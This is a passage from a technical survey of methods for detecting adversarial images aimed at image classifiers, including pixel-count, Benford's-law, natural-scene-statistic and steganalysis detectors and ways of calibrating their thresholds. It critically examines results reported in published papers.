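where $Y$ is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an adversarial one. This pushes $D$ towards zero for clean images and up to at least $m$ for adversarial ones. Unlike MagNet, AEPECKER needs adversarial images for training, and Zuo and colleagues used 10,000 of them per attack, with as many clean images. They tested each version on 1,000 of each kind.

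| Images | Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 97.1% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner L0 | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| MNIST | JSMA | 99.7% | 0.1% |

The clean images were all ones that the classifier labelled correctly, so the false-positive rates don't cover images that it misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on JSMA images caught 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner L0 images, and one trained only on Carlini-Wagner L0 images caught 98.7% of JSMA images. This is good evidence that the two attacks leave similar traces.

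The JSMA results depend partly on Zuo and colleagues' choice of $\theta=1$, which moves each chosen value by the full range in a single step. Inpainting alone repaired these images best with $\alpha=0$, which marks no dark pixels. The classifier then labelled 96.1% correctly, compared with 77.3% at $\alpha=0.2$. This would be expected if the attack only brightens pixels, because inpainting dark ones would then damage parts of the image that the attack hadn't changed. A smaller $\theta$ would allow fainter changes, which the rule might not mark.

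The Siamese network may not need inpainting. When Zuo and colleagues replaced it with a reduction in colour levels, which removes hardly any of the altered pixels, the detector still caught 99.6% of JSMA images and 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner ones, with 2.1% false positives. They credit the Siamese design, but the network may simply have learned to recognise isolated, garish pixels in the submitted image, in which case comparing it with the processed copy adds little.

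Newer attacks still fit the first expectation. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an attacker may change at most $k$ pixels but can set each one to any value. The paper calls the sign of the gradient the most reliable guide at a single pixel, and following that sign sets each channel to its minimum or maximum, which gives eight possible colours. AEPECKER's rule marks all of them except white, because it exempts bright areas. An attacker could therefore avoid the marks by using only white pixels, although the Siamese network might still detect them.

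### The adaptive tests

Zuo and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, each on 100 CIFAR-10 images. For the first, they measured the share of altered pixels with values below $\alpha$ or above $\beta$. This share rose to about 90% as the Carlini-Wagner search reduced the number of altered pixels. They then made the search try other routes whenever the share passed 80%. The share stayed below 80% for only 5% of the images.

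The 90% figure needs a comparison with unaltered pixels. If one extreme channel is enough for a pixel to count, 78% of pixels ($1-0.6^3$) would count by chance, assuming independent and evenly spread channel values. Channels in real images tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the 78%, but many unaltered pixels must still count.

In the second attack, the researchers inpainted the image after each optimisation step and checked whether it still fooled the classifier. If it didn't, they ran the optimiser again, ten times in all. This produced an evading image in 7% of cases.

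Both attacks generate candidates and discard those that fail. Neither includes the detector's score in the quantity it minimises, even though an attacker could follow the Siamese network's gradients. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks exist and leave them for later work. Their second search also altered fewer than 2% of the pixels, or about 20 per image, whereas a real attacker may accept smaller changes to more pixels. Attacks that limit both the number and the size of the changes already exist, including the one in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The 5% and 7% success rates therefore come from two fairly weak searches, and a better one could succeed much more often.

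### Street lamps and single pixels

A simplified rule based on AEPECKER's marks rejects an image if it has more than $k$ isolated extreme pixels. Suppose a pixel counts if its brightness is below 0.2 or above 0.8 and none of its eight neighbours is extreme in the same direction.

The one-pixel attack, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one test for this rule. It searches for a pixel position and a colour that together change the label, usually with an evolutionary algorithm that needs only the classifier's outputs. The counts below are illustrative, for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The daytime photograph has two bright glints on a car, and the night scene has 40 distant street lamps, each one pixel wide.

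| Image | Pixels altered | Isolated extreme pixels | Verdict at $k=5$ | Verdict at $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime photograph, clean | 0 | 2 | accept | accept |
| Night scene, clean | 0 | 40 | reject | reject |
| Daytime photograph, one-pixel attack | 1 | 3 | accept | reject |
| Daytime photograph, every pixel changed by one grey level | 50,176 | 2 | accept | accept |

At $k=5$, the rule rejects the clean night scene and accepts both attacks. At $k=2$, it catches the one-pixel attack, but only because the daytime photograph happened to have two glints. The rule would also reject a clean photograph with three. Raising $k$ to 40 makes the rule accept the night scene, but it also lets an attacker alter 38 isolated pixels in the daytime photograph, not far below the 48 that Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed on average against Inception v3. The attacker can also alter pixels in touching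 pairs, which the rule doesn't count.

The pixel count does not detect the dense attack at any sensible $k$, because changing a pixel by one grey level affects the count only if that pixel was already at the edge of the extreme range.

Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file makes little difference to this kind of count. Rounding leaves pure black and pure white unchanged, and clipping, which sets out-of-range values to 0 or 1, tends to create extreme pixels. Attacks that minimise L0 do tend to produce the extreme pixels this rule counts, but street lamps in ordinary photos produce them too.

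### Later detectors for attacks on few pixels

Fixed limits treat a white pixel the same way in a snowfield and in a coal cellar. In 2024, Esipov, in *An approach to detecting L0-optimized attacks on image processing neural networks*, replaced them with two measurements of how unusual a pixel is. One adds up, over the colour channels, how far the pixel is from the average of its neighbours. The other is the Mahalanobis distance,

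$$m=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^T S^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $x$ is here the pixel's colour, $\mu$ the image's average colour and $S$ the covariance matrix of its colours. This measures how far the pixel is from the image's usual range of colours. The pixel's score is the product of the two measurements, and a single pixel above the threshold is enough to reject the image.

On CIFAR-10, Esipov's detector was 94.3% accurate for the one-pixel attack and 98.3% for JSMA. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false positives, so we can't tell from these figures how many clean images the detector rejects. It would probably give a high score to a lone lamp in a dark street, for example, because the lamp differs from both its neighbours and the rest of the picture. The figures still compare well with some earlier results that Esipov reviews. One detector's accuracy ranged from 36.67% to 100% depending on the classifier.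 Another reached only 9.1% because it checked just the positions it rated most influential, and the attack often succeeds at other positions.

One threshold doesn't suit every attack and dataset. Esipov, Basov and Kletenkova (2025), in *Detection of L0-optimized attacks via anomaly scores distribution analysis*, therefore use the distribution of scores across all pixels. AEPECKER can also miss concentrated changes because it is designed to ignore large connected regions. Yesipov, Kletenkova and Popov (2026), in *Adversarial patch detection method via mathematical transformations*, look for rectangular patches and estimate their boundaries.

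Most of this evidence comes from very small pictures. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies and finds that CIFAR-10 is the dominant dataset. One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1/50,176 of a typical input to a photograph classifier. The larger image also has many more natural specks that could trigger a false alarm. One detector listed in the review, an autoencoder for medical slides, caught every attack but also flagged imaging artefacts.

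In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare a batch of submitted images with a set of clean ones, using the classifier's internal features rather than pixel counts. They report almost certain detection with batches of only ten images at a distortion budget of 4/255. However, the alarm applies to the whole batch, and a harmless change in the kind of pictures customers send can also trigger it.

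AEPECKER also targets only one kind of attack. For L2 attacks, the same researchers built a separate detector, which erases random pixels and restores them by inpainting (*Exploiting the Sensitivity of L2 Adversarial Examples to Erase-and-Restore*, 2020).

### Values that are exactly zero

Detecting dense attacks requires a different count, taken over the whole image. *Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) counted values of exactly 0.0 in images from the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, after each classifier's pre-processing. For Inception v3, the average rose from 0.1 zeros per clean image to 178,271 per adversarial image, out of 268,203 channel values. Clean images had at most five zeros, while adversarial images had at least 14,778. For ResNet50 and VGG19, two other photograph classifiers, about 99% of the values became zero.

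Such a perfect separation is suspicious, and it arises because the pictures for ResNet50 and VGG19 are largely blank. Their largest change averaged about 144 grey levels, compared with one to two and a half for Carlini and Wagner's own attack on Inception v3. Lindqvist traces the problem to the toolbox that ran the attack, which automatically sets the range to which it clips values and seems to have used 0 to 1. ResNet50's pre-processing subtracts an average colour, so its inputs run from about −124 to 151, and clipping them to between 0 and 1 erases the picture. A person couldn't label a blank image correctly either, so most of these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, and the count is detecting a mismatch between the toolbox and the classifier.

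An attacker could defeat even that by saving the images as 8-bit files, which hold only whole grey levels. Inception v3's pre-processing turns a grey level $g$ into $g/127.5-1$, which is zero only at 127.5. ResNet50's subtracts 103.939, 116.779 or 123.68, depending on the channel, so it never turns a whole level into zero either. Saving the picture therefore removes the exact zeros but leaves it blank. The few zeros in clean images probably came from resizing, which creates fractional levels.

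Lindqvist also proposes detecting FGSM and PGD attacks with a budget of 8 grey levels by rejecting any image in which every value is at least 8 levels away from pure black and pure white. This rule wrongly rejected 21 of 1,000 clean photographs. It relies on Lindqvist's observation that both attacks raised every dark value and lowered every bright one. Normally, the attacks change each value according to the sign of the gradient, which would push roughly half of the black values below zero, and clipping would return those to black. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 and then pulling each value back within the budget would produce the pattern Lindqvist saw, so the rule probably depends on the same mismatch.

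### Leading digits

Zago, Baldissera and colleagues (2021), in *Benford's law*, tried a less fragile count. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of real-world numbers:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\Big(1+\frac1d\Big),\qquad d=1,\dots,9.$$

About 30% of the numbers start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. Raw pixel values rarely follow the law, but the sizes of brightness changes between nearby pixels often do. The method therefore applies Sobel filters, which estimate the horizontal and vertical change at each pixel, and combines the two into one gradient magnitude. It then finds the share $\hat P(d)$ of magnitudes that start with each digit. The score is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares:

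$$s(x)=\max_d\Big|\sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat P(j)-\log_{10}(d+1)\Big|.$$

The researchers attacked 1,000 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At the best threshold, the score separated 94.7% of images for PGD with an L-infinity budget and 81.8% with an L2 budget. The researchers don't report false-positive rates. If these percentages are accuracies on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the false-positive rates could be as high as 10.6% and 36.4%.

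The likely mechanism doesn't depend on one toolbox. Clean photographs contain gradients of very different sizes, from faint ones in the sky to strong ones at edges, and values spread this widely usually follow Benford's law. A dense attack adds changes of similar size everywhere. If their signs were random, each Sobel filter would typically return about $\sqrt{12}\,\epsilon$, or $3.5\,\epsilon$, in smooth areas, so the leading digits would bunch together. Co-occurrence statistics, which count how often neighbouring values appear together, can pick up the same disturbance. But harmless random noise would have much the same effect, and the experiments compare attacked images only with clean ones, so a grainy night photograph might well score as high as an attacked image.

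Rounding can also raise the score of a clean image. If a smooth background brightens by exactly one grey level per pixel from left to right, the Sobel filters return 8 at every point, so every leading digit is 8 and the score is 0.90, close to the maximum. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the same gradient is 0.031, the leading digit is 3 and the score falls to 0.48. A threshold chosen on one scale may therefore fail on the other. Zago and colleagues also compute the gradient directly on the attack's output, without first saving it as an 8-bit file, so some of the separation between clean and adversarial images may come from fractional grey levels that a real submission wouldn't contain.

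Clipping removes part of the perturbation in black and white areas, but not enough to hide it on MNIST. The flat black background of a clean image has a gradient of zero, which has no leading digit. The perturbation that remains after clipping fills that background with measurable gradients.

Zago and colleagues leave attacks that change only a few pixels to future work. Changing one pixel affects only the eight gradients around it, out of about 50,000 in a 224 by 224 photograph, so in a textured picture it moves the score by at most about 0.0002.

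## Scoring image quality and pixel statistics from one image

Benford's law is one regularity that most photographs share, and detectors can use many others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and large differences occur mainly at the edges of objects. After a program evens out local brightness and contrast, the pixel values in most pictures follow a similar bell-shaped distribution. An attack changes pixels in whatever direction misleads the classifier. That direction has little to do with these patterns, so the attack tends to disturb them. A detector can measure the disturbance from the submitted image alone, but it can recognise an attack only if the disturbance is larger than the normal differences between clean images.

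### Gradient energy

One of the simplest scores adds up how much the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, divides that total by the image's overall brightness:

$$T(x)=\frac{(Gu)^{\top}P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the image in greyscale and $u$ is the same image with an extra layer of pixels copied around its border. The matrix $G$ computes the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and $P$ weights them. Corbino uses "mimetic" operators for $G$, which are as accurate at the border as in the interior, so the border doesn't raise the score. Their order $k$ can be 2, 4, 6 or 8, and higher orders use more neighbouring pixels. At order 2, the numerator is essentially the sum of squared differences between adjacent pixels.

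To see why an attack raises $T$, suppose it moves every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ in no particular pattern. The difference between two neighbours then changes by either 0 or $2\epsilon$, with a mean square of $2\epsilon^2$. Counting both directions, the attack adds about $4\epsilon^2$ per pixel, so

$$T(x')\approx T(x)+\frac{4\epsilon^2}{m},$$

where $m$ is the average squared brightness. With $m=0.2$, a budget of 16/255 would add 0.079.

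Corbino tested the detector on one photograph of peppers, resized to 227 by 227 pixels. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled the clean photograph "bell pepper" with a confidence of only 0.41. FGSM with a budget of 16/255 changed the label to "doormat", and 20 steps of PGD with the same budget changed it to "maraca" with a confidence close to 1. At order 2, the clean photograph scored 0.0229, compared with 0.0937 for the FGSM version and 0.0445 for the PGD version.

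PGD was the more effective attack but raised the score less. Corbino attributes the smaller increase to PGD changing some values by less than the full budget, whereas FGSM changes every value by the full amount.

The experiment also included a smooth change with the same maximum size, a sine wave that rises and falls twice across the picture. It left the score at 0.99 times its clean value. The wave adds roughly 2,600 times less gradient energy than random changes of that size. The detector therefore responds to fine-grained changes but barely responds to smooth ones, some of which can also fool classifiers.

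How well $T$ works depends on the attack's budget and on the clean images a service receives. The next table lists Corbino's measurements alongside some calculated scores. Scores for the smaller FGSM budgets are calculated on the assumption that the added energy scales with $\epsilon^2$.

| Image | $T$ at order 2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peppers, clean | 0.0229 | measured |
| Peppers, PGD at 16/255 | 0.0445 | measured |
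| Peppers, FGSM at 16/255 | 0.0937 | measured |
| Peppers, FGSM at 8/255 | 0.041 | calculated |
| Peppers, FGSM at 4/255 | 0.027 | calculated |
| Peppers, FGSM at 1/255 | 0.023 | calculated |
| Clean peppers in dim light, with camera noise | 0.062 | calculated |
| Clean fabric with fine stripes | 0.077 | calculated |

The fabric has stripes two pixels wide that alternate between brightness 0.4 and 0.6. The dim picture has a root-mean-square brightness of 0.1 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. Darkening alone doesn't change $T$, but the camera's noise doesn't shrink as the light dims, so it makes up more of the total.

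The clean fabric and dim pictures both score higher than the PGD image. A threshold between 0.0229 and 0.0445 separates the clean peppers from both attacks, but it would also reject these two pictures. At 4/255, FGSM would raise the score by only 19%, which is probably much less than the normal variation between photographs.

Corbino recommends setting the threshold from a set of clean images but doesn't measure a false-positive rate. Raising the order to 8 increases the ratio to the clean score to 5.05 for FGSM and 2.23 for PGD. That may not improve detection, because higher orders also give more weight to fine detail in clean pictures. The evidence is one photograph at one fairly large budget. Corbino also concedes that an attacker who minimises $T$ while fooling the classifier could bring it close to its clean value, though the attack would then succeed less often or need a larger budget.

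### Natural scene statistics

A score can allow for differences between pictures by comparing each pixel with its surroundings. Designers of no-reference quality metrics developed this approach to measure blur, noise and compression. One of these metrics, BRISQUE, describes a picture by the statistics of its locally normalised pixels, known as natural scene statistics. Kherchouche, Hamidouche and Deforges (2020) used such statistics to detect adversarial images. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche, 2021) describes the detector in full.

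The first step subtracts the local mean from each pixel and divides by the local contrast:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+c}.$$

The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from a 7 by 7 window that gives more weight to pixels near its centre. The tiny constant $c$ prevents division by zero. In most clean photographs, the histogram of $\hat I$ is roughly bell-shaped.

If FGSM moves each pixel in a perfectly flat patch of sky up or down by 0.03, the local mean hardly changes and the local standard deviation becomes about 0.03, so the normalised values cluster around $+1$ and $-1$. A change of one grey level would produce almost the same two peaks if $c$ is small enough. In gravel with a local standard deviation of 0.1, a change of 0.03 shifts the normalised value by only about 0.3. The normalisation therefore makes faint changes stand out in smooth areas, although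 real skies contain noise that partly hides them.

The second step fits a generalised Gaussian distribution to the normalised values:

$$f(v;\beta,\sigma^2)=\frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\,e^{-(|v|/\alpha)^\beta},\qquad \alpha=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma(1/\beta)}{\Gamma(3/\beta)}}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of all the values and $\beta$ sets the shape of the curve. A $\beta$ of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, a lower value gives a sharper peak with longer tails, and a higher value gives a flatter top. The program estimates $\beta$ by matching simple averages, such as the square of the mean absolute value divided by the mean square. That ratio is 0.64 for a bell curve and 1 for values that are all $+1$ or $-1$, so the altered sky would raise the estimate of $\beta$.

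The histogram doesn't show where the values are in the image, so the method also multiplies each value by its horizontal, vertical and two diagonal neighbours. Products of similar neighbours are mostly positive, and random changes make negative products more common. For each of the four directions, the method fits the products with an asymmetric version of the distribution, which has a mean, a shape, and separate variances for the left and right sides. These four values per direction, plus the two from the histogram, make 18 features.

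BRISQUE uses such features to predict how people would rate an image. Kherchouche and colleagues instead give the 18 features to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups. They trained a separate classifier for each dataset, using 1,000 clean images and the PGD versions of those images.

| Images | FGSM caught | PGD caught | Carlini-Wagner caught | False-positive rate |
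|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (64 by 64 photographs) | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2.3% |

The AUC was above 0.997 on every dataset. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results may partly reflect the attack settings. The study's Carlini-Wagner attacks used confidence settings of 20 and 50, which produce larger perturbations than needed to change the label. The researchers describe their attacks as white-box, meaning the attacker has full access, but they don't describe one that tries to keep the detector's score low. When they attacked the defence as a whole, they targeted a noise filter that cleans up rejected images.

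The detector performed much worse in a later test. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), by Hamidouche, Fezza and others, again trained it on PGD images with an L-infinity budget. The paper reports excellent results on MNIST except against Carlini-Wagner, but poor results against PGD with L1 and L2 budgets, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA. The researchers expect that training on more kinds of attack would help. If so, the 18 features contain useful information about those attacks, but the boundary learned from one attack doesn't transfer reliably to others.

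Other detectors of the period did no better in tests against several attacks at once. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) ranks this detector first among earlier detectors that train on adversarial images. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) reports that the detector had the best overall score among earlier methods and took three and a half minutes to train.

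### Quality ratings

Detectors can also use quality metrics directly. Harguess, Miclat and Raheema (2017), in *Using image quality metrics to identify adversarial imagery for deep learning networks*, used no-reference metrics to compare several collections of adversarial images with popular image datasets. They wanted to find both adversarial images and ordinary poor-quality pictures that might confuse a classifier. Akhtar, Monteiro and Falk (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Using No-Reference Image Quality Features*, combined ten quality features in a simple detector for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They call the results promising for several attacks and other kinds of added noise.

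Treating noise and attacks alike suits an operator who wants to reject any image the classifier might get wrong. It is less useful for identifying attackers, because a customer with a bad camera would trigger the same alarm.

Feng and Cai (2020), in *Towards Robust Classification with Image Quality Assessment*, tested how well a quality rating works by itself. The rating comes from a neural network that learned from human ratings of distorted pictures. The network rates patches of the image and averages the results, which Feng and Cai put on a scale from 0 to 1. They attacked photographs from ImageNet with a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel many images.

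The clean photographs had an average rating of 0.454 (standard deviation 0.106), and the altered ones averaged 0.383 (standard deviation 0.074). If the ratings in both sets followed bell curves, the AUC would be only about 0.71. Rejecting every image rated below 0.3 caught 4.21% of the altered images, and raising the limit to 0.35 caught 47.25%. The metric did better on pictures that aren't recognisable as anything, though these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. The 0.3 limit caught 96.7% of one set of them and 54.11% of another.

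The 4.21% figure includes failed attacks, since the classifier, ResNet-152, still labelled 55.42% of the altered photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the accepted images was 54.69%, which implies that the 0.3 limit rejected only about 2.6% of the photographs that did fool it. The same limit rejected 2.44% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random.

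Feng and Cai then combined the quality rating with the classifier's five highest probabilities and trained a support vector machine on all six numbers. This detector caught 65.95% of the altered images and wrongly rejected 8.57% of clean ones. By the same calculation, it caught about 89% of the altered images that fooled the classifier and nearly half of those that didn't.

Most of the improvement likely comes from the probabilities. The median confidence in the top label was 0.929 for clean photographs and 0.452 for altered ones. An attacker can remove that difference by continuing the attack until confidence in the wrong label is as high as it normally is for a clean photograph, as PGD did with the peppers. The test also made detection easier, since the training and test images carried the same universal perturbation and the clean ones were all photographs that ResNet-152 labels correctly.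 Attackers can also manipulate learned quality ratings.

### Features from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in a picture by making small changes to its pixels, and steganalysis is the search for those changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had already called adversarial examples a kind of accidental steganography when several groups took up the comparison in 2018.

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues adapted one of the oldest methods in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. Their detector predicts each pixel from the eight around it and averages the prediction errors, giving more weight to smooth areas. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean MNIST digits and had no false positives in their tests. Against PGD on an ordinary classifier, the detector caught none of the adversarial images at a distortion budget of 0.05, 52.9% at 0.1 and all of them from 0.2 upwards.

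PGD images made to attack a robust classifier were much harder to detect. The detector caught only 4.7% of them at a budget of 0.3 and 84.8% at 0.4. Schöttle and colleagues found that these attacks change more pixels, and change them more evenly, which leaves each pixel closer to the value predicted from its neighbours. Making a classifier more robust can therefore make the remaining attacks harder to detect. The paper states elsewhere that the detector separates these images perfectly from 0.31 upwards, but its own table gives a detection rate of 13.7% at 0.33.

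More recent methods count patterns among neighbouring pixels. The set of features known as SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) starts with the differences between neighbours, such as

$$D_{i,j}=X_{i,j}-X_{i,j+1}$$

for a horizontal row, with $X$ in whole grey levels. It keeps only differences between $-3$ and 3, which discards most object edges. It then estimates how likely each difference is, given the previous two:

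$$M_{a,b,c}=\Pr\big(D_{i,j+2}=a \mid D_{i,j+1}=b,\;D_{i,j}=c\big).$$

Suppose four neighboring pixels in a smooth area have grey levels 100, 101, 102 and 103. Subtracting each level from the one before it gives $-1$, $-1$ and $-1$, a common sequence in gradual shading. If an attack changes each pixel by one level, to 101, 100, 101 and 104, the differences become 1, $-1$ and $-3$, which is a rarer sequence. One rare sequence isn't enough to show that an image was attacked, but thousands of them shift the probabilities measured across the image.

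Each of the three differences can take seven values, giving $7^3=343$ probabilities. SPAM calculates these probabilities in eight directions, then averages the four horizontal and vertical sets and, separately, the four diagonal sets, which leaves $2\times343=686$ features. The spatial rich model (SRM) extends the idea with 45 ways of predicting a pixel from its neighbours. It rounds the prediction errors and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring errors occurs, giving 34,671 features in total.

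In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested both sets of features on 40,000 ImageNet photographs, with VGG-16 as the attacked classifier. Their detector is an ensemble of simple linear classifiers, each using a random subset of the features. They also weighted the features by how likely an attack was to change each pixel. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

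| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Weighted SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 grey levels | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 2 grey levels | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

MagNet and feature squeezing detected almost none of the DeepFool images in Puccetti and colleagues' tests, so a detection rate of 95% is impressive. However, the weights take a lot of computation to estimate. For Carlini-Wagner, the method runs 100 targeted attacks on each image.

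Each detector in the table was trained and tested on the same attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack could run several detectors side by side, but a clean image would then have to pass all of them. The combined false-positive rate of the four weighted SRM detectors would be between 7.7%, if their mistakes overlap completely, and 17.5%, if their mistakes never overlap.

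The method also needs large images, and Liu and colleagues say it doesn't do very well on MNIST or CIFAR-10. A 32 by 32 image contains only 928 horizontal sequences of three differences from which to estimate 343 probabilities, while a 224 by 224 image contains nearly 50,000 such sequences.

Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't directly target their detector because it isn't a neural network. Other researchers have since evaded a detector based on SPAM. Later work has combined these features with neural networks. Gao (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, feeds SRM's prediction errors into one branch of a network and the original image into another.

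### Steganography on both sides

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tested steganalysis on attacks against newer classifiers, then used steganography to improve the attacks. They compared three detectors: SRM, a colour version of SRM with 18,157 features, and SRNet, a neural network built for steganalysis. They trained all three on 15,651 pairs of clean and FGSM images, with the FGSM images made to attack EfficientNet-b0, a photograph classifier. The attacks kept distortion as low as they could. They also produced whole-number pixel values, so the perturbations would survive saving as an ordinary image file.

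At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detection rates were as follows. The L2 distances are in grey levels.

| Attack | Average L2 | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD with an L2 budget | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN (a faster attack that minimises L2) | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

These perturbations are very faint. Changing 7,056 of the image's 150,528 values by one grey level would produce an L2 distance of 84. SRNet still detected more than 93% of such images, although it had trained only on FGSM. PGD fooled the classifier in 88% of cases, but fooled both the classifier and SRNet in only 5.9%.

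Bonnet and colleagues couldn't reproduce Liu and colleagues' good results with SRM, and suggest that the cause may be finer attacks or rounding to whole grey levels. The distances support the first explanation. The smallest FGSM budget in Liu and colleagues' study changes every value by two grey levels, which gives an L2 distance of 776, or 2.7 times the average in Bonnet and colleagues' study. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier detectors were trained separately on each attack and some had higher false-positive rates.

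The researchers then took the attacker's side. An attack usually produces fractional pixel values, which the attacker has to round. Instead of rounding each to the nearest level, their method chooses the whole-number changes $\ell_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i w_i(\ell_i)+\lambda L(\ell),$$

where $w_i$ is the cost of changing value $i$ and $L$ is negative when the classifier gets the image wrong. The method searches for the smallest $\lambda$ that still produces a wrong label, so it spends no more on fooling the classifier than it has to. One choice of cost, from a steganography method called MiPod, is $w_i(\ell_i)=\ell_i^2/\sigma_i^2$, with $\sigma_i^2$ the estimated local variance. Changes are cheap in gravel and expensive in clear sky, where local statistics would reveal them most easily. HILL, another steganography method, also steers changes towards textured areas.

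A third method, GINA, processes the pixels in 12 groups, one after another. It reduces the penalty for a change to one ninth if the change has the same sign as the average of the changes already made nearby, including those in other colour channels. Neighbouring values therefore tend to change in the same direction, which preserves the differences between them.

The results below are for PGD against EfficientNet-b0. The number of options is how many whole-number changes the method may choose from for each value.

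| Rounding method | Average L2 | Caught by colour SRM | Caught by SRNet | Fools classifier and SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low distortion | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% | 5.9% |
| HILL, 4 options | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% | 12.9% |
| MiPod, 4 options | 114 | 72% | 82.6% | 15.3% |
| GINA, 2 options | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| GINA, 4 options | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% | 69.9% |

The paper's text gives the 69.9% for two options, but its table gives it for four. Against GINA, the colour version of SRM was no better than guessing, because it flagged clean images about as often as adversarial ones. Hiding changes in texture, as HILL and MiPod do, helped only a little, and the large improvement came from coordinating changes between neighbouring pixels and across colour channels.

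GINA's perturbations were also larger, with up to 2.8 times the L2 distance of the ordinary version. They would therefore be easier to detect if the true distance could be measured, even though they are harder to detect from pixel statistics. Even the largest average distance corresponds to a PSNR of about 52.6 dB, and Bonnet and colleagues report that the changes remained invisible.

Bonnet and colleagues did not train SRNet on images made with GINA, and they leave that test for later work. Retraining might help SRNet detect more of these images. But the attack used only general knowledge of which changes steganalysis tends to detect, not SRNet's gradients or outputs, so an attacker with access to the detector could probably do better too. Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender.

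## Setting the threshold

Designers usually set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate, the share of clean images the detector rejects, and then finding the threshold that produces that rate.

### The quantile procedure

The designer collects $n$ clean images that played no part in building the score, processes them exactly as the service would process real submissions, and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

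$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest score and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector rejects any image that scores above $\tau$. With 1,000 clean images and a target of 5%, $k$ is 951, so 49 of the clean images score above the threshold.

The procedure needs no adversarial images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses it because a defender doesn't know which attacks to expect, and sets a 2% target. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) applies it to reconstruction distances with a 5% target.

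*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), whose detector looks for abnormal changes between a classifier's layers, proves that this rule keeps the chance of a false positive at or below $\alpha$. If a new clean image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined order. The rule rejects the image only if its score lands in the top $n+1-k$ places, which make up at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. The proof requires the designer to settle how the score is computed before looking at the calibration images.

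The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, so a single set can give a higher false-positive rate. The same paper repeated the calibration 100 times with a target rate of 5% and measured the actual rate on 5,000 other clean images. With 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate averaged 5.25%, but one run in twenty exceeded 8.3%. With 2,500 images, one run in twenty exceeded 5.8%. *PASA* (2024) also warns that a detector is very unlikely to reproduce its validation rate exactly on test images.

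A strict target for the false-positive rate requires a large calibration set. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the formula needs at least 9,999 clean images. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the detector accepts every image.

### Rules that assume a shape or an attack

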